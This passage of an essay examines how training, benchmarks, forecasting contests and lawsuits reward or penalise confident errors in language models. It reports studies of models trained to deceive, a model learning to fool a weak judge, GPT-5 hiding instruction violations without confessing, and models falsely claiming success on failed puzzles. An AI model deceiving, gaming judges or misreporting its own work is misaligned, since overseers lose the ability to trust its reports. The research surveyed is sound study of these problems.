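With a correlation of 0.77, any number of models is worth less than two independent people. The three models are old, but better ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they were individually accurate or came from the same developer.

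Mixing models seems to help somewhat. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, with some primed to hold a false view, their accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models, which also had different personas. In the panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority did so more often (27.8% against 11.1%).

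Kenton and colleagues used the same parameters for the solver and the critic, which is the extreme case of similarity between the two. This can still work, because finding a fault in a finished solution may be easier than avoiding it. It is less promising for catching a false belief about the world, such as a wrong birthday, because the critic is likely to share it.

### Scoring answers against other answers

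Peer prediction makes use of agreement between models and needs no judge of the truth. Economists devised it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models. A third model, called the expert, states how probable it finds one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the help earns

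ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before)

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the expert starts at 50%, and the expert knows that two honest models agree 80% of the time. An honest answer then scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when the other model agrees and −0.92 when it disagrees, for an average of 0.19. A model that gives the opposite of its real answer averages −0.64. A vague answer leaves the expert at 50% and scores zero, so a model does not gain from vagueness as Davies's doctor did.

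Qiu and colleagues tested this reward on a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to deceive. Training it on peer-prediction scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When models instead judged answers directly, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The proof that honest answers get the highest reward assumes that all the models have the same expectations about how answers correlate. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption, but then need many participants and experts whose views are independent draws from the same population. The error correlations above suggest that a dozen commercial models would not be very independent. Also, in the version in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), a model that consistently swaps "true" and "false"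 gets the same reward as an honest one.

Peer prediction has a more basic limitation as a check on overconfidence, which is that it rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even when the belief is false. A model that believes a common myth can score well by repeating it to other models that believe it too. Peer prediction may then reinforce the myth, whereas a forecaster's Brier score would eventually expose it.

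### Rewards for admitting an error

Authors can also correct or retract a claim themselves, but the admission may harm their reputation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that disincentive for models. After answering, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original answer. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for reporting its own misbehavior and still keep what it gained from it. The method is therefore an amnesty rather than a sanction. The *Lancet* contributors who admitted weaknesses to their editor were in a similar position, since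 their work had already been published.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which it behaved well in the total, so if it misbehaved half the time, it would have hidden about one violation in eleven. In another experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth was easier than inventing a consistent story.

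OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and that nearly all the cases they missed arose because the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits their use against overconfidence, because a model that is sure of a false answer will not report it as a mistake. Confessions are better suited to a model that can recognise when it has guessed.

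*ReCrit* (2026) rewards correction more directly. A model answers, receives criticism and answers again. It gets the largest reward for replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and the largest penalty for abandoning a right answer. It gets a small reward for keeping a right answer and a small penalty for staying wrong. Without the large penalty, a model might learn to change its answer whenever it was criticized.

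If developers do not reward a model for admitting failure, how often it does so depends partly on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model by example to say when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 times, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic, caused the admission rate to vary between 19% and 85%.

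Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty also lowered false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures. In separate programming experiments, directly rewarding admissions increased them while the model still made some, but did not bring them back once they had disappeared.

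## Deployed models: public scores, forecasting records and lawsuits

In the training experiments, the researchers who found a model's errors also set its rewards. After release, other people find most of the errors: companies that run benchmarks, organisers of forecasting contests, and people a chatbot has made false claims about. They can penalise the developer or whoever relied on the model, but only the developer can change the model.

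### Why leaderboards reward guessing

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that most leaderboards encourage confident errors, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which version of a model to release. A developer might train a model to say "I don't know", see its accuracy score fall, and drop the idea.

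Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no instructions about scoring and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told that guessing is free | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
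| GPT-5-mini | Told that guessing is free | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini had a higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored higher when the prompt made clear that it should guess. Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

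Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another model to mark replies to real users' requests out of ten. That model is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal. The survey covers only what developers advertise. One of the four leaderboards, for instance, belongs to a much larger collection that includes a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct answer.

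When refusals count as failures, a model that declines a question for safety reasons loses as many points as one that declines because it is unsure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some questions on safety grounds, and Vals AI, a testing company, normally let an older Claude model answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

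### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more benchmarks for invented answers would help, since developers and customers focus more on the main benchmarks. They would rather add an open rubric to those, with the penalty for an error included in each question. To test whether this would change which system scores highest, they took four leading models of late 2025 and added a simple check. The model answers twice and compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores without and with the check.

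| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

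The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, but it made GPT-5 more reliable. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions answered wrong, which for GPT-5 fell from about 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points.

The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if nobody tells the model about it. Stating the rule also stops caution from lowering the accuracy score, as the third column shows. This is partly because, when errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never declines. This is a fair way to model a system that reads the rules and adapts, but the third column therefore tests a different method from the others.

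Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Most abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The I-CALM experiment found a similarly weak response to stated payoffs.

The check cannot catch an error that the model makes twice, such as a popular myth, and it needs three replies where an ordinary answer needs one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like real use. They suggest that a benchmark could instead set a suitable penalty for each question and keep it hidden, to test whether the model can judge for itself how serious an error is. Somebody would still have to decide how bad each error is.

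The experiment shows that a developer would gain from caution if leaderboards changed, but not that any leaderboard will change. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so at least one large developer knows the argument well.

### Scores on a benchmark that deducts for errors

At least one public leaderboard already deducts points for errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions from business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the benchmark began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The table gives three later results. Its two right-hand columns are calculated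 from the rounded score and accuracy, so they are approximate.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads the current ranking. Easier questions do not explain the progress, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores. The models also do not seem to have memorised the published questions, since scores across 86 models were almost identical on the public questions and a secret set.

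Fable 5.2 was wrong on 12% of questions, down from 24% for Fable 5.1. Most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. If Fable 5.2 had guessed as readily as Fable 5.1, it would have been wrong on about 15% of questions, so greater caution explains roughly a quarter of the drop. When Fable 5.2 does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Google's newest models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not get right, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. A low rate is not hard to achieve, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

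Which kind of model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. A cautious model that got 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong would score 48 on this benchmark, well behind Fable 5.2. If the penalty were 9 points per error instead of 1, the cautious model would score 32 and Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, though Fable 5.2 might answer fewer questions if told about the larger penalty. Someone choosing a model for medical or legal questions should therefore look at the share of wrong answers as well as the ranking.

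### Forecasting contests

A forecasting contest comes closer to the public record that Sam Wang risked in 2016, because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions. The forecasting website Metaculus holds contests for bots that use language models to make predictions. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers.

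Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the combined forecasts of the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave. If the professionals say 70% and the bots 57%, and the event happens, the bots score about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season in which the two teams competed.

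| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. In the spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. In the summer, four individual professionals still beat every bot.

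*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed that a bot was in first place on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time one had won. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a benchmark that compares AI systems with the elite forecasters from Tetlock's research.

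Like the Brier score, these scores reflect more than calibration. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a betting market, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably did better. A bot could therefore earn a respectable score on those questions by repeating the price.

### Whether anyone acts on the records

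Companies that sell forecasts use their track records as advertising. De Neufville, who works with one of them, Preseen, mentions that it came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents predictions from Preseen, Mantic and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts. Bots from Preseen and Mantic had finished in the top five of the spring bot contest. Bright Line Watch may well have chosen these two firms partly because of their records, but it might have chosen such prominent firms anyway.

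It is less clear that the records affect the developers of the underlying models. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest, runs several searches at once, uses models from more than one company and combines the results. Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, which give each model the same short instructions and a summary of the news. One of these came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, conducted after the previous contest, concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the software built around them matters much more. A start-up with a bad record can rewrite that software without changing the language model.

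The third item on the checklist, tracing a claim to its speaker, is therefore only partly met. The simple bots test the models more cleanly, and newer models do not always rank higher. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots and its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, though the difference could be chance. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, the developers of general models have improved their models' forecasting, whether or not they were trying to.

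The direct rewards are also small. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers $175,000 a year in prizes, which is little to a company that spends billions on training, and bots cannot win prizes in the Metaculus Cup. Even a developer that cared about its forecasting record might not produce a chatbot that admits doubt in conversation. A chatbot asked for Adam Kalai's birthday doesn't have to state a probability, as a bot in a forecasting contest does.

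### Lawyers and airlines

Courts can impose larger penalties, and the first people they penalized were users. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, it answered yes. In June 2023 the judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Later penalties have been heavier. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from past cases were false.

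In such cases, the penalty falls on the lawyer, who vouched for the brief by signing it and could most easily have caught the error. Checking whether a decision exists takes minutes. OpenAI owed nothing in either case, though it may still lose business if lawyers respond by using its model less. But if lawyers keep using the model and check every citation, the penalty will have made them more careful without changing the model.

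A company that puts a chatbot on its website, by contrast, speaks to customers through it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

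In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that a company can escape liability by treating its chatbot as the speaker. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place around the time that OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the principle does not depend on the technology. The company should also be liable under the economists' theories, because the chatbot has nothing to pay with.

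### Defamation suits against developers

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and when an AI model generates the statement, the defendant can be the model's developer. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 usually protects websites from such suits over what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why that protection does not extend to text generated by a company's AI. A public figure who sues must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

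In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an early defamation case over ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The court found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him.

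Two later suits, both against Google, have survived its attempts to end them early. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's models accused him of sexual assault, invented a criminal record for him and placed him at the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware court decides only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, not whether the allegations are true. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory.

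Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that this included statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. These statements could easily be further confident errors. But Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams, before hearing any evidence, declined to rule out that the model might understand its own programming.

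James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. He says that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026. Google had pointed to its notice that AI "may include mistakes", but whether users saw one was in dispute. Keene filed an amended complaint in October. He too has to prove actual malice.

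A regional court in Munich, Germany, went further on 28 May 2026 and found Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had linked two publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) explains that German law treats an ordinary search engine more leniently because it only helps people find what others have written. The Overviews made claims that appeared in none of the search results, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. It reasoned that the victims could otherwise have sued neither Google nor the websites. Google argued that users know such summaries are unreliable and can follow the links. The court rejected this defence and remarked that the argument undercut Google's own product.

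The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a maximum fine of €250,000 per violation. The order is temporary, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

| Case | Latest ruling | Who has had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Penalty of $5,000, June 2023 | The lawyers and their firm |
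| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | About 812 Canadian dollars, February 2024 | The airline |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Nobody |
| Munich publishers against Google | Temporary injunction, May 2026 | Google, most of the legal costs |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Case may proceed, July 2026 | Undecided |
| *Keene v. Google* | Part of the case may proceed, September 2026 | Undecided |

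None of these rulings has yet required a developer to pay damages for a false statement by its model. The threat of damages may matter more than the payments so far, just as the fear of losing a client keeps the adviser honest. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on one page of the complaint and apparently $250 million on another.

### What developers did in response

If legal threats affected training, a model should stop making a false claim once its developer has heard about it. The two American complaints allege that false claims continued after Google had been told about them. Starbuck first alerted Google in December 2023, and a Google employee wrote to him. By February 2024 she had told him that her efforts had failed and that she had resigned. Google replaced the model, Bard, with Gemini that month. Starbuck wrote to Google's lawyers in the summer of 2025, and all 22 statements in his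 suit date from the weeks and months after that. Keene says that Google privately apologised in 2025, and that an Overview in June 2026 again included the claim that he was serving a life sentence.

Both sets of allegations come from people seeking damages, and no court has tested either. Still, it would not be surprising if some false accusations persisted, because a language model composes a new answer each time. A developer that suppresses one false accusation may find a slightly different one in its place, whereas a newspaper can correct the one article that contains an error. The statements Starbuck lists vary widely, from stalking to a shooting.

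Where developers clearly responded, they mostly restricted the model's output or access to it instead of changing the model itself. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT named him as a culprit in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write his name. In 2025, the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a Google model, had invented a rape allegation against her. Google removed Gemma from a website where people could try it, but kept offering it to programmers.

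A filter on a name costs little and protects only one person. The Munich injunction could similarly protect only the two publishers, because Google can obey it by showing no summaries for searches about them. Google's spokesperson described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". To make a developer reduce its overall error rate, a court would have to make it expect that errors about people who have not yet complained will also cost it money.

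Meta may be a partial exception. Starbuck sued it in 2025 because its chatbot had also said he was at the Capitol riot, and dropped the case that August after a settlement. In a joint statement, the company said that it had already made its AI more accurate, and that Starbuck would advise it on political bias and on reducing invented answers. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a lawsuit changing a model, but the only evidence is the joint statement, which gives no figures.

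Adding disclaimers is another easy response, and the law partly encourages it. The warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but did not help Google in Munich. A notice that AI may make mistakes appears under right and wrong answers alike, so readers cannot use it to decide which answers to doubt. In calibration terms, it has no discrimination. When a court accepts such a notice as a defence, the developer has less reason to train a model that expresses doubt when it should.

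Public scores have had a clearer effect on what developers do. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Google, by contrast, reported plain accuracy on SimpleQA when it announced Gemini 3, although SimpleQA's creators did not mean it to be used that way. A developer that publishes a net score has a reason to train for it, but it may also have published the score because its model was already cautious and did well on it.
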